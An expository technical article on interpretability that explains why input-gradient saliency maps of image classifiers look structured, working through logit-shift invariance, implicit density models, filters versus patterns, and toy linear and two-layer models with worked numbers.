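# Why the input-gradients of image classifiers form structured maps

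## What gradient maps are and the explanations offered for their structure

A gradient map is a picture of how strongly each pixel of an image affects one output of an image classifier, typically a neural network trained on photographs with labels such as "goldfish" or "minivan". To make the map, researchers compute the derivative of the network's output for one class with respect to every pixel. They then draw the derivatives as an image of the same size, bright where a small change to the pixel would change the output a lot. Gradient maps are also called saliency maps, and people use them to find out which part of a photograph a network relies on.

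Training adjusts a network to label photographs correctly, without constraining its input-gradients, yet the gradient map for a photograph of a bird often looks something like the bird. This is surprising because adding the same function of the input to every class output can change the gradients arbitrarily without changing any prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed this out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* and asked why the maps of ordinary networks have any structure at all.

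### A classifier with four pixels

A classifier small enough to work through by hand can illustrate the terms. It takes grey images with four pixels, a and b in the top row and c and d below them, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. It has two classes, "column" for images with one bright column and "row" for images with one bright row. The classifier contains four units. The left-column unit computes max(0, a + c − 1), so it is zero unless both left pixels are bright. The other three units do the same calculation for the right column, the top row and the bottom row. Replacing negative values with zero in this way is called ReLU, a very common non-linear step in image networks. The score for "column" is four times the sum of the two column units, and the score for "row" is four times the sum of the two row units. These scores are the *logits*, written f_i(x) for class i and image x.

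Take an image with a = 0.9, b = 0.2, c = 0.8 and d = 0.1, a slightly uneven bright left column. The left-column unit gives 0.7, the top-row unit 0.1 and the other two 0, so the logits are 2.8 for "column" and 0.4 for "row". The *softmax* turns logits into probabilities:

p(i|x) = exp f_i(x) / Σ_j exp f_j(x)

The sum runs over the classes. For this image the probabilities are 0.92 for "column" and 0.08 for "row". The *cross-entropy* loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true label, here about 0.09 if the label is "column". Training a real network means changing its weights step by step to lower the average loss over the labelled images. An *ordinary classifier* is a network trained this way, with no added term for robustness or for modelling the images themselves.

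An *input-gradient* is the list of derivatives of one output with respect to all the pixels. Raising pixel a or c by 0.01 raises the "column" logit by 0.04, while small changes to b or d have no effect because the right-column unit is off. The *logit-gradient* is therefore 4 at a and c and 0 at b and d, which looks like a bright left column on black. For an image with a bright right column, the same classifier gives a map with a bright right column. The map traces the object only because the four units were built as line detectors, and nobody builds such detectors into a real network.

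The map depends on which output is differentiated. The *log-probability gradient*, the derivative of log p(column|x), is 0 at a, −0.33 at b, 0.33 at c and 0 at d. It is 0 at a because brightening that pixel raises the score for "row" exactly as much as the score for "column". Pixels b and c have nonzero values because they distinguish a left column from a top row. Work on gradient maps mostly uses the logit, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, July 2026) follows that convention for problems with many classes.

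### Maps of a large network in 2013

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used input-gradients to measure how much each pixel matters to a convolutional network, which runs the same small filters over every position of the image. The network was trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes from the ImageNet challenge. Their reasoning began with a linear score, w·x + b, in which the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the input-gradient. The pixels with the largest derivatives are the ones that need to change least to affect the score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object.

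To draw the map, they took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. They repeated this for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph and averaged the maps, which will have evened out some noise. Each map requires a single backward pass through the network.

They also tested the maps by entering them in the 2013 ImageNet localisation competition, where an entry must name the object and draw a box around it. They built a colour model of the foreground from the pixels in the top 5% of the map, and one of the background from those in the bottom 30%. A standard segmentation algorithm, GraphCut, then divided the photograph by colour, and the largest connected piece of foreground determined the box. With five guesses allowed per image, the error was 46.4%. The winning entry, which unlike theirs was trained on boxes, had an error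 of 29.9%. Their own entry from the year before, also trained with full supervision, had an error of 50.0%.

That is a good result for a network that was never trained on bounding boxes. More than a third of the error probably comes from wrong class labels rather than misplaced boxes, since the network's classification error with five guesses was 17.7% on the validation images. But much of the success came from the colour segmentation, which Simonyan and colleagues added because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. They reported no run that replaced the map with a fixed blob at the centre of the frame, which might also have done well because photographers tend to centre their subjects. The competition therefore supports the modest claim that the strongest gradients fall on the object often enough to start a segmentation.

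### Four meanings of "structured"

People mean several things when they call a map structured, and one is that it falls on the object. Boxes measure this crudely. ClickMe, a dataset in which people clicked on the parts of a photograph they found informative for recognising the object, allows a finer measure. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) rank the pixels by the network's attribution map and by the human clicks, correlate the two rankings, and divide the result by the agreement among the people. A value of 1 means the map agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

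A map can also resemble the edges of the image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared maps from several methods with the output of an edge detector, a classical filter that marks sharp transitions and uses no training or class information. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants, which discard negative values on the way back through the network. The plain gradient was less similar. They compared pairs of maps numerically using SSIM, which scores the similarity of local patterns, the correlation between histograms of edge directions, and rank correlation with and without the signs of the derivatives. Because objects have outlines, an edge map is easily mistaken for a map of the object, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that this can lead to confirmation bias.

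Gradient maps can also resemble the *score*, a quantity from statistics that is unrelated to class scores. If p(x) is the probability density of natural images, high for plausible photographs and low for static, the score is ∇ log p(x), the direction in which a small change to the image raises its probability fastest. Viewed as a picture, the score shows which changes would make the image more typical. There is no known formula for p(x) for photographs, but diffusion models, which are image generators trained to remove noise, provide an estimate of the score. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of x at noise level σ, the estimated score of the density blurred by that noise is (D(x, σ) − x)/σ².

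Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, compared input-gradients with scores obtained in this way from the density of images within a class. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which passes both pictures through another network and compares the activations. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity well on patches of photographs, but pictures of gradients differ from photographs, so small differences in LPIPS probably deserve little weight.

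The remaining, practical sense is whether the map predicts which pixels one can remove without harm. In the pixel-perturbation test, researchers overwrite the pixels that the map ranks lowest and measure the effect on the classifier. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring accuracy or probabilities rather than logits, for the same reason that logit-gradients are suspect. But accuracy may fall because the overwritten images look unlike the training data. The remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) addresses this by training a new network on the masked images. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) refines ROAR into DiffROAR, which trains one network on images that keep only the top k% of pixels by gradient size and another on images that keep only the bottom k%, then subtracts the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking scores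 zero on average. Retraining measures the information that the pixels hold for a new network, which may differ from what the original network used.

A map can be structured in one of these senses but not in another. Shah and colleagues recount that plain gradients ranked pixels no better than chance when tested with ROAR, although viewers find many maps of this kind convincing.

### The noise

The raw gradient map of an ordinary classifier also contains speckle, with bright pixels scattered over the background and gaps in the object. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) described raw maps as typically noisy and offered two possible explanations. The scattered pixels might matter to the network's decision, or the derivative might fluctuate so sharply between nearly identical images that its value at a single point means little.

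Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the gradients:

(1/N) Σ_n ∇f_i(x + g_n)

SmoothGrad typically averages the gradients over about fifty copies of the image, each with a fresh draw of Gaussian noise g_n at a level of 5 to 20% of the pixel range. Averaging the gradients gives the gradient of the averaged classifier output, so a SmoothGrad map of an ordinary classifier is the plain gradient map of a blurred version of that classifier. These maps are visibly cleaner, but it is still uncertain whether the noise they remove encodes real features of the learned model (*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, 2025). Display choices make this harder to judge, because a map in absolute values looks different from one in signed colours, and capping the brightest 1% of pixels brings out faint detail.

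An explanation of gradient maps therefore has to account for both the bird and the speckle. It also has to apply to ordinary classifiers, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds, such as *robust classifiers*. The usual way to make a robust classifier is *adversarial training*, in which an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image, within a fixed limit, that raises the loss most, and the network trains on the altered image. The gradients of robust classifiers look much more like meaningful features than those of ordinary classifiers, which is why *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses adversarial training for the classifier that steers its image generator.

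### Five explanations

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that an ordinary classifier contains a model of the data's density without anyone having trained it to. Treat exp f_i(x) as an unnormalised density for images of class i. If the classes are equally common, then

p(x|i) = exp f_i(x) / (Z/C)

where C is the number of classes and Z is a constant that does not depend on x. Bayes' rule applied to these densities returns the ordinary softmax, so the reading is consistent with how the classifier works. Take logarithms and differentiate, and the constant disappears: the logit-gradient is the score of this *implicit density model*. On the poster for their paper, Srinivas and Fleuret write the hypothesis as an approximate equality between the logit-gradient and the score of the true data. Speckle would then be the part of the score that the implicit model gets wrong.

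A simpler explanation is that gradient maps show where the evidence for a class is in the image. The evidence that an image shows a bird rather than a dog is in the bird, so a map of that evidence will look like a bird. Most people who use gradient maps assume this. Shah and colleagues stated the assumption explicitly, as the claim that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction, in order to test it. Srinivas and colleagues give a theoretical version. They divide an image into *signal*, the part that carries information about the label, and *distractor*, the part that carries none, such as a background that varies independently of the animal in front of it. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier, one computed from the true class densities, lie entirely in the signal. On this account, the speckle in a trained network's gradient maps would come from the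 ways the network differs from that classifier.

The structure might instead come from the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a network with a single convolutional filter and found that the gradient marks edges whatever the filter's weights are. The gradient is constant in uniform regions, where every ReLU near a pixel is in the same state, and changes at edges, where the ReLU states change. They tentatively suggest that something similar holds for deeper networks.

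The maps may also be structured because training stores traces of the training images in the weights. In a linear model, the input-gradient is the weight vector. Srinivas and colleagues cite a standard result that, with a penalty on large weights, this vector is a weighted sum of training images. A sum of many images can look both structured and messy. Shah and colleagues describe a related effect in networks, which they call feature leakage, where the map for one image highlights places where other training images have their signal. They present this as a fault in the maps, and treating it as a source of the maps' structure goes beyond their claim.

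The last account relies on the idea of a *data manifold*. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, and nearly all such lists look like static. Natural images presumably occupy a thin, curved surface, the manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space of all such lists. Small changes along the surface, such as a shift in lighting, turn one plausible image into another, while changes off it add something like static. Srinivas and colleagues argue that when training penalises the size of the gradient, the part off the surface can shrink without reducing accuracy, but the classifier needs the part along the surface to tell the classes apart. On this account, the remaining gradient points along the surface and looks like a change to a real image, and speckle is off-surface sensitivity that training has not yet removed.

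They developed this argument for robust classifiers, and *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) still uses it to explain why some models expose more of their training data. The argument extends to ordinary classifiers only if ordinary training also smooths the network a little. Srinivas and Fleuret had raised that possibility earlier to explain why an implicit density model might form.

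The five accounts overlap, and more than one could be true. For each account, the table gives one prediction that does not follow from the other four.

| Source of the structure | Where the idea comes from | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit density model | Srinivas and Fleuret | Worsening the density model makes the maps noisier, even if accuracy hardly changes |
| Shape of the evidence | Simonyan and colleagues; Srinivas and colleagues, for the best possible classifier | A pattern without label information stays dark, however sharp its edges |
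| Architecture | Adebayo and colleagues | A network with random weights already gives maps with the image's outlines |
| Data written into the weights | Srinivas and colleagues, for linear models; Shah and colleagues, for leakage | The map for one image contains traces of other training images |
| Lost sensitivity off the data manifold | Srinivas and colleagues | Maps gain structure as the response to off-manifold noise falls relative to the response to on-manifold noise |

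## Adding the same function to every logit

Two networks can give every image the same class probabilities and still have completely different gradient maps. Srinivas and Fleuret prove this in a few lines. Take a classifier with logits f_i(x), choose any differentiable function g(x), and add it to the logit of every class. The softmax of the new logits is

exp(f_i + g) / Σ_j exp(f_j + g) = e^g exp f_i / (e^g Σ_j exp f_j) = p(i|x)

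Adding the same function g(x) to every logit f_i(x) multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^g. This factor cancels, so the probabilities stay the same, and so does the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on them. But each logit-gradient changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g. If t is a picture of a teapot and g(x) is a large multiple of t·x, every logit-gradient map of the new classifier shows a teapot, whatever photograph goes in.

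A simple numerical example is a classifier that labels two-pixel images "left" or "right" according to which pixel is brighter. Its logits are 2u for "left" and 2v for "right", where u and v are the brightnesses of the left and right pixels. The table shows the effect of three choices of g at the image u = 0.8, v = 0.3. Each gradient lists the derivative with respect to u first, then v. The last two columns split the logit-gradient into two parts, which the next paragraphs derive.

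| Added function g | Logits | p(left) | Logit-gradient of "left" | Class part | Shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6, 0.6 | 0.73 | (2, 0) | (0.54, −0.54) | (1.46, 0.54) |
| −2u + 5v | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.73 | (0, 5) | (0.54, −0.54) | (−0.54, 5.54) |
| −u − v | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.73 | (1, −1) | (0.54, −0.54) | (0.46, −0.46) |

The map for "left" highlights the left pixel when nothing is added to the logits. Adding −2u + 5v to every logit makes the map highlight only the right pixel, although the classifier still predicts "left" with the same probability.

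### The class part and the shared part

The logarithm of the softmax is log p(i|x) = f_i(x) − log Σ_j exp f_j(x). Moving the last term to the other side and differentiating gives

∇f_i(x) = ∇ log p(i|x) + ∇ log Σ_j exp f_j(x)

The first term, the *class part* of the logit-gradient, depends only on the probabilities, so adding g doesn't change it. The second term, the *shared part*, is the average of all the logit-gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. It is the same for every class, and adding g to every logit adds ∇g to it.

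The relative size of the two parts depends on the classifier's confidence. With two classes, the class part is (1 − p(i|x)) times the difference between the two logit-gradients, so it shrinks as p(i|x) approaches 1. Multiplying both logits of the two-pixel classifier by five raises p(left) to 0.993. The logit-gradient is then (10, 0), but the class part is only (0.07, −0.07). On a confidently classified image, nearly all of the logit map comes from the part that the probabilities don't determine.

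The argument does not apply to some other maps. The log-probability gradient contains only the class part. The difference between two logits is also unaffected, because g cancels, and it equals log(p(i|x)/p(j|x)). Both cases fit a theorem in *Observation-Aligned Mask Priors for Learning Physical Fields from Authentic Occlusions* (2026): if adding the same amount to every logit leaves a function of the logits unchanged, that function depends only on the softmax probabilities. The gradient of the probability is p(i|x) times the log-probability gradient, so its map differs only in brightness.

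In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) use the shift argument to recommend generally differentiating the probabilities rather than the logits. If a pixel raises every logit at the same rate K, it has no effect on the classification, but a logit map shows it with brightness K. Two training runs could therefore produce equivalent classifiers whose logit maps rank the pixels in opposite orders. They make an exception for methods that fail when a confident network's probability gradients shrink towards zero.

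In practice, logit maps can be more useful. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) measures how much of a planted trigger pattern each map recovers, and finds that for gradient-based methods, logit maps locate the trigger better than probability maps. That would be odd if the part shared by all logits were arbitrary in trained networks, since logit maps include that part and log-probability maps don't.

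### Logits as log-densities

The shared part has a meaning of its own in the implicit density model. Srinivas and Fleuret trace the link between softmax classifiers and density models back to Bridle (1990). Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, read the logits as a joint density over images and labels:

p(x, y) = exp f_y(x) / Z

Summing over the labels gives a density over images alone:

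p(x) = Σ_y exp f_y(x) / Z

Z is a constant, so the shared part equals the score of this density over all images. Differentiating log p(x, y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x) then gives the split of the logit-gradient. The logit-gradient is the score within a class even if the classes are not equally common, because a class's frequency is another constant and has zero gradient.

Under the density reading, adding g changes the density of each class. In the original two-pixel classifier, the density of "left" images is proportional to exp(2u), so a typical "left" image has a bright left pixel and a right pixel of any brightness. Adding g = −2u + 5v makes the density proportional to exp(5v), so a typical "left" image now has a bright right pixel. One of these density models is clearly much worse than the other, but their classifications are identical.

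*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) explains why in general terms. The same function can define a joint distribution over images and labels or a conditional distribution of labels given an image, depending on whether it is divided by one constant for all images and labels or by a separate total for each image. With a separate total for each image, g(x) cancels. Cross-entropy fits only the conditional distribution, so ordinary training never compares the density of one image with that of another.

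Grathwohl and colleagues added a second objective that does make this comparison. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network reached 92.9% accuracy and could also generate images. The same type of network reached 93.6% without the density objective and without batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. A network can therefore use the shared part for a real density model and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Srinivas and Fleuret investigated whether ordinary training does something similar by deliberately making the implicit density model better or worse.

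### Which shared function training produces

Cross-entropy does not depend on g, but a trained network still has particular logits, which the training procedure determines. In most classifiers, the last layer is linear and computes f_i(x) = w_i·h(x) + b_i, where h(x) is the list of features from the earlier layers and each class has its own weights w_i. The mean logit is w̄·h(x) + b̄, where w̄ and b̄ are averages over the classes. Adding the same vector to every w_i changes w̄ and adds the same function to every logit, so cross-entropy does not constrain w̄.

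The derivative of the loss with respect to logit j is p(j|x) − y_j, where y_j is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the y_j each add up to 1, so these derivatives add up to zero across the classes. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes each weight by a fixed multiple of its derivative, so the changes to the w_i add up to zero and w̄ stays the same. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) gives this derivation for language models, including for SGD with momentum, which also uses derivatives from earlier steps.

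Most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The loss does not depend on w̄, so w̄ decays exponentially. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived the rate in *Neural Mechanics* and checked it on VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier. The measured sums of last-layer weights followed the predicted curves almost perfectly. By their formula, w̄ falls to about 2% of its starting value after 40,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.001.

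This has a consequence for gradient maps. Once w̄ has decayed to zero, the mean logit is the same for every image, and a little algebra gives

∇f_i(x) = (1/C) Σ_j ∇ log (p(i|x) / p(j|x))

where C is the number of classes. The right-hand side contains only probabilities. In a network like this, the logit map is the average of the contrasts between class i and each of the classes, and no free function remains. The two-pixel classifier with −u − v added is of this kind, and its map (1, −1) is a sensible description of what separates "left" from "right". Srinivas and Fleuret warn that individual logit-gradients may be uninformative about the underlying classifier. That holds for networks in general, but it seems too pessimistic for ones trained with SGD and enough weight decay.

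If the mean logit is constant, the class probabilities also determine the implicit density, because log p(x) then equals minus the average of log p(j|x) over the classes, plus a constant. The density is lowest for images to which the classifier assigns every class the same probability, and it rises as the classifier rules classes out. It could still resemble the real density, but only to the extent that the classifier's probabilities happen to track how typical an image is.

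Not every network ends up in this state. Without weight decay, w̄ keeps its random starting value, which is usually small because it averages many random vectors. A penalty computed on the logits or their gradients can move w̄, because the derivatives no longer have to cancel. Adam, which rescales the step for each weight by the recent size of its derivatives, also moves w̄. Kar (*Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, 2026) trained a linear softmax classifier with 512 classes using twelve methods. SGD moved w̄ by less than 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error, while Adam moved it by 0.66. Kar studies the output layer of language models, but the same algebra applies to image classifiers.

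*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) also gives some evidence of a shared function in a trained image network. It reports that changing an image's brightness shifts the logits of a robust classifier, even though nothing in training pushes such shifts to follow image features.

### A small, fast sine wave

Srinivas and Fleuret have a separate argument against loss-gradients, which the common shift cannot touch. When the true label is i, the loss-gradient is the log-probability gradient with its sign reversed. They add a wave of tiny amplitude ε and high frequency m to the loss. For an image with D pixels, one such wave is

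g(x) = ε sin(m(x_1 + … + x_D))

The loss changes by at most ε, but each derivative can change by as much as mε, and the changes over all D pixels can total mεD. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while each pixel's derivative can change by up to 10. Two classifiers with almost equal losses everywhere can therefore have very different loss-gradients.

A trained network is unlikely to behave like this example. The wave completes a cycle whenever one pixel changes by about 0.0006 of its range, so roughly six full cycles fit between neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image, which are about 0.004 apart. If real loss surfaces rippled that fast, gradients would be useless for predicting the effect of any change that an image file can store. But moving each pixel by a few grey levels in the direction given by the sign of its derivative often changes an ordinary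 classifier's answer.

Milder fluctuation is harder to rule out, and the SmoothGrad paper gives it as one of two explanations for speckle. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image would remove the fast sine wave but leave a smooth addition such as −2u + 5v unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that loss-gradients are close to zero on images the network classifies confidently, so a little noise left over from training can dominate them even when the network is fairly smooth.

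Retraining is a more direct check. If gradients were mostly accidental, two networks trained from different random starting weights should produce unrelated maps for the same image. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained 200 networks with different random seeds on each of two image datasets and compared the gradient maps of pairs of networks. As a baseline, they measured how similar one network's maps are for different images.

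The two datasets gave very different results. On microscope images of colorectal tissue, two networks' maps for the same image had a pixel correlation of 0.92 and an SSIM of 0.82, compared with 0.00 and 0.18 for different images in one network. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothes, the correlation was 0.61 in both comparisons, while the SSIM was 0.25 between networks and 0.50 between different images in one network. A different random wave in each network would push the correlation between networks towards zero, which fits neither dataset. But the fine detail of the clothing maps apparently depends heavily on the random seed, and some of their correlation may come simply from the pictures' blank borders.

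Black and colleagues also prove that two classifiers can assign the same label to every input and still have arbitrarily different gradients, except near the boundary between the classes. Their construction preserves only the labels and lets the confidence change, so it doesn't need a rapidly oscillating function. Cross-entropy does depend on confidence, so training has less freedom to change the gradients than the theorem allows.

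These constructions show that a low loss does not require structured gradients. Researchers have also trained networks to produce chosen gradient maps while classifying as well as before. This does not imply that the structure in ordinary networks is accidental, because ordinary training reaches only some of the networks that would achieve the same loss. The agreement between the maps of separately trained tissue classifiers suggests that something the runs shared, such as their architecture or their data, shapes the maps.

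## Linear and two-layer models in which the gradient can be calculated

For some very small models, one can exactly calculate the best possible classifier, the true score of the data and the effect of training. One can then test the explanations without relying on how a map looks, although not every result carries over to large networks.

### Two pixels with shared noise

Take images with two pixels, where a brightness of 0 means mid-grey and negative values are darker. Images of class 1 have a mean of (1, 0), images of class 2 have a mean of (−1, 0), and the classes are equally common. Around these means the brightnesses follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance matrix in both classes:

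Σ = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

Each pixel has a variance of 1. The covariance of 0.9 means the two pixels usually brighten or darken together, as they would if the lighting varied between photographs. Only pixel 1's mean differs between the classes.

Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of the best possible classifier, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the class means:

log p(1|x) − log p(2|x) = (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x = 10.53 x₁ − 9.47 x₂

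If the two logits add up to zero, as they do after SGD with enough weight decay, f₁ is half of this expression and f₂ is −f₁. The logit-gradient of class 1 is then (5.26, −4.74) for every image. This classifier is right 98.9% of the time, and no classifier can do better on these images.

The true score of class 1 is −Σ⁻¹(x − μ₁), which changes from image to image. At x = (2, 0) it is (−5.26, 4.74), exactly opposite to the logit-gradient.

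| Image x | Logit-gradient of class 1 | True score of class 1 | True score of class 2 | Difference between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (5.26, −4.74) | (−5.26, 4.74) | (−15.79, 14.21) | (10.53, −9.47) |
| (1, 0) | (5.26, −4.74) | (0, 0) | (−10.53, 9.47) | (10.53, −9.47) |
| (0, 0) | (5.26, −4.74) | (5.26, −4.74) | (−5.26, 4.74) | (10.53, −9.47) |

At (2, 0), pixel 1 is already brighter than typical for class 1, so darkening it makes the image more typical of that class. But brightening it further still raises the odds of class 1, because class 2 becomes even less plausible. The classifier depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is the same for every image.

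Adding the same function, g(x) = −½ xᵀΣ⁻¹x, to both classes' logits turns them into the true log-densities, up to a constant, without changing any prediction. So even a perfect classifier need not model the density of its data, and high accuracy is not evidence that a network's logit-gradients approximate the score. Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis could still be true of trained networks, but something other than accuracy would have to make it true.

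### Filters and patterns

Pixel 2 has the same distribution in both classes, so it can't distinguish them on its own. Its weight is nearly as large as that of pixel 1 because it measures the noise in pixel 1. Subtracting 0.9 times pixel 2 from pixel 1 lowers the noise variance from 1 to 0.19 without changing the difference between the classes. The classifier is right 98.9% of the time with both pixels, compared with 84.1% for one that uses only pixel 1.

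Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, made this point about brain imaging, where researchers often read the weights of a linear model as a map of the brain areas involved. The weights form a *filter*, which extracts a signal from the measurements. A *pattern* describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement. Multiplying the filter w by the covariance matrix of the inputs, Σ_x, gives the pattern, up to a scale factor:

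a = Σ_x w

For the two-pixel images, Σ_x is [[2, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], because pixel 1 also varies between the classes. The filter (5.26, −4.74) then gives the pattern (6.26, 0), which is zero at pixel 2. Brain researchers still use this correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic brain recordings because the raw weights often fall on sources that carry no relevant signal and only cancel noise.

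The gradient map of a linear model is a filter, but people tend to read it as a pattern. The two agree if the noise is uncorrelated and equally strong in every pixel. Replacing Σ with the identity matrix gives log-odds weights of (2, 0), the difference between the class means.

In photographs, by contrast, neighbouring pixels are usually almost equal. When the noise in neighbouring pixels is strongly correlated, a good filter can have large weights of opposite sign side by side, which would look like speckle in a gradient map. So some of the speckle in real maps may reflect useful noise cancellation, though the example doesn't show how much.

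Pixel 2 is also a counterexample to the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues that the gradients of the best possible classifier lie entirely in the signal. It counts as a distractor because it has the same distribution in both classes. In the proof, the distractor part of the score is the same for every class, but at (2, 0) the second component is 4.74 for class 1 and 14.21 for class 2.

The proof would work if the distractor were also independent of the signal within each class. A background lit by the same sun as the animal fails this condition. The explanation based on the shape of the evidence therefore makes a weaker prediction than it seemed to. A pattern without label information should stay dark only if it also contains no information about the noise in the informative pixels.

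Srinivas and colleagues similarly claim that minimising the squared error in a linear model gives zero weight to any pixel uncorrelated with the label. This claim fails in the same way. With labels of +1 and −1, the best linear fit to the two-pixel images has weights (0.84, −0.76) and a mean squared error of 0.16. Removing pixel 2 raises the error to 0.50.

A penalty on large weights brings the filter closer to the pattern. Adding the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error changes the weights to (0.39, −0.17). The weight on pixel 2 is now less than half the magnitude of the weight on pixel 1, down from nine tenths.

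### Weights as sums of training images

During training, the weights move first along the pattern and then towards the filter. If the two-pixel classifier starts with zero weights, the first step of gradient descent changes them in the direction (1, 0), and the noise-cancelling weight on pixel 2 appears only in later steps.

Every step adds a weighted sum of training images to the weights. This also holds for the first layer of a deep network if the layer is *dense*, meaning that each of its units has a separate weight for every pixel. Let W be the matrix of these weights, with one row per unit, so that Wx is the layer's output before the ReLU. The derivative of the loss on training image x_i is

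∂ℓ_i/∂W = δ_i x_iᵀ

where δ_i lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of Wx_i. Each row of this matrix is a multiple of the image. After any number of gradient steps without weight decay, the weights are therefore

W = W₀ + Σ_i c_i x_iᵀ

where W₀ contains the random starting weights and c_i collects the multiples of image i. By the chain rule, the input-gradient of an output f is Wᵀv(x), where v(x) lists the derivatives of f with respect to the entries of Wx. Substituting for W gives

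∇f(x) = W₀ᵀ v(x) + Σ_i (c_i · v(x)) x_i

The first term is a combination of random vectors and looks like static. The second is a sum of training images with positive and negative weights. The gradient map should therefore combine noise with some structure from the data, whether or not the network models a density.

The sum also depends on x, the image whose map is being drawn. A ReLU that outputs zero passes no gradient back, so training image i contributes mainly through units that were active for it during training and are also active for x. Training images that activate the same units as x therefore contribute more. If most of them show birds, the sum could plausibly look like a bird, though the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

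The prediction is weak when the training set is large. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, which is almost certainly enough to write any map as a weighted sum of the images. The result constrains the map only in directions perpendicular to every training image. If u is such a direction, then Wu = W₀u, so training does not change the first layer's response to u. For example, the corner pixel in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, is black in every image. If black has the value 0, the weights from that pixel never change.

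Weight decay removes the random term. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, start from the fact that the derivative of the loss, including the weight penalty, is zero once training has converged. For n images and a penalty of strength λ, this means

W = −(1/nλ) Σ_i δ_i x_iᵀ

The weights are then only a sum of training images. So the standard result for linear models with a weight penalty also holds for the dense first layer of any network, if training converges.

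### What remains of the random starting weights

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) calculates the size of the random term. The network has d inputs, m hidden ReLU units and one output. The first-layer weights start as Gaussian noise with variance 1/d, a standard choice, and gradient descent or SGD trains them on two classes with the logistic loss. The output weights stay fixed at ±1/√m. All the training data lie in a linear subspace with d − ℓ dimensions, so they have no component in the ℓ directions orthogonal to it.

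Take any image in the subspace, and suppose that k of the m hidden units are active for it. Melamed and colleagues prove that the part of the input-gradient pointing out of the subspace has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the starting weights. The proof is short because training never changes this part of the weights, so the off-subspace gradient is simply a sum of the random vectors that the active units started with. The same reasoning gives an upper bound twice as large.

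Photographs lie fairly close to a flat subspace, though not exactly in one. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variance. If the images lay entirely in those 216 directions and half the units were active, the off-subspace gradient would almost certainly have a length between 0.48 and 0.96. The theorem doesn't give the size of the rest of the gradient, so it proves that the off-subspace noise remains after training but not that it is visible in the map.

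The theory predicts that the static should be unrelated between networks with different random seeds, but shared by two images that activate the same units in one network. In the clothing maps of Black and colleagues, the fine detail depends on the random seed, which fits the first prediction, although other causes could also produce this dependence.

The static should also shrink if the network starts with smaller weights. Melamed and colleagues tested this indirectly in a three-layer network. They divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors and measured how far an attack had to move an input to change its label. The inputs were points on a sphere in 28 of 784 dimensions, and MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions. With smaller starting weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data subspace had to move the input further, while the distance for attacks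 within the subspace barely changed.

Weight decay has a similar effect. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, it multiplies the off-subspace weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, so after T steps the upper bound has shrunk to (1 − ηλ)^T of its initial value. The mean last-layer weights decay at the same rate, so a network trained for a long time with strong weight decay should contain little leftover static. Any speckle in its maps must then have another source, such as noise cancellation or the architecture.

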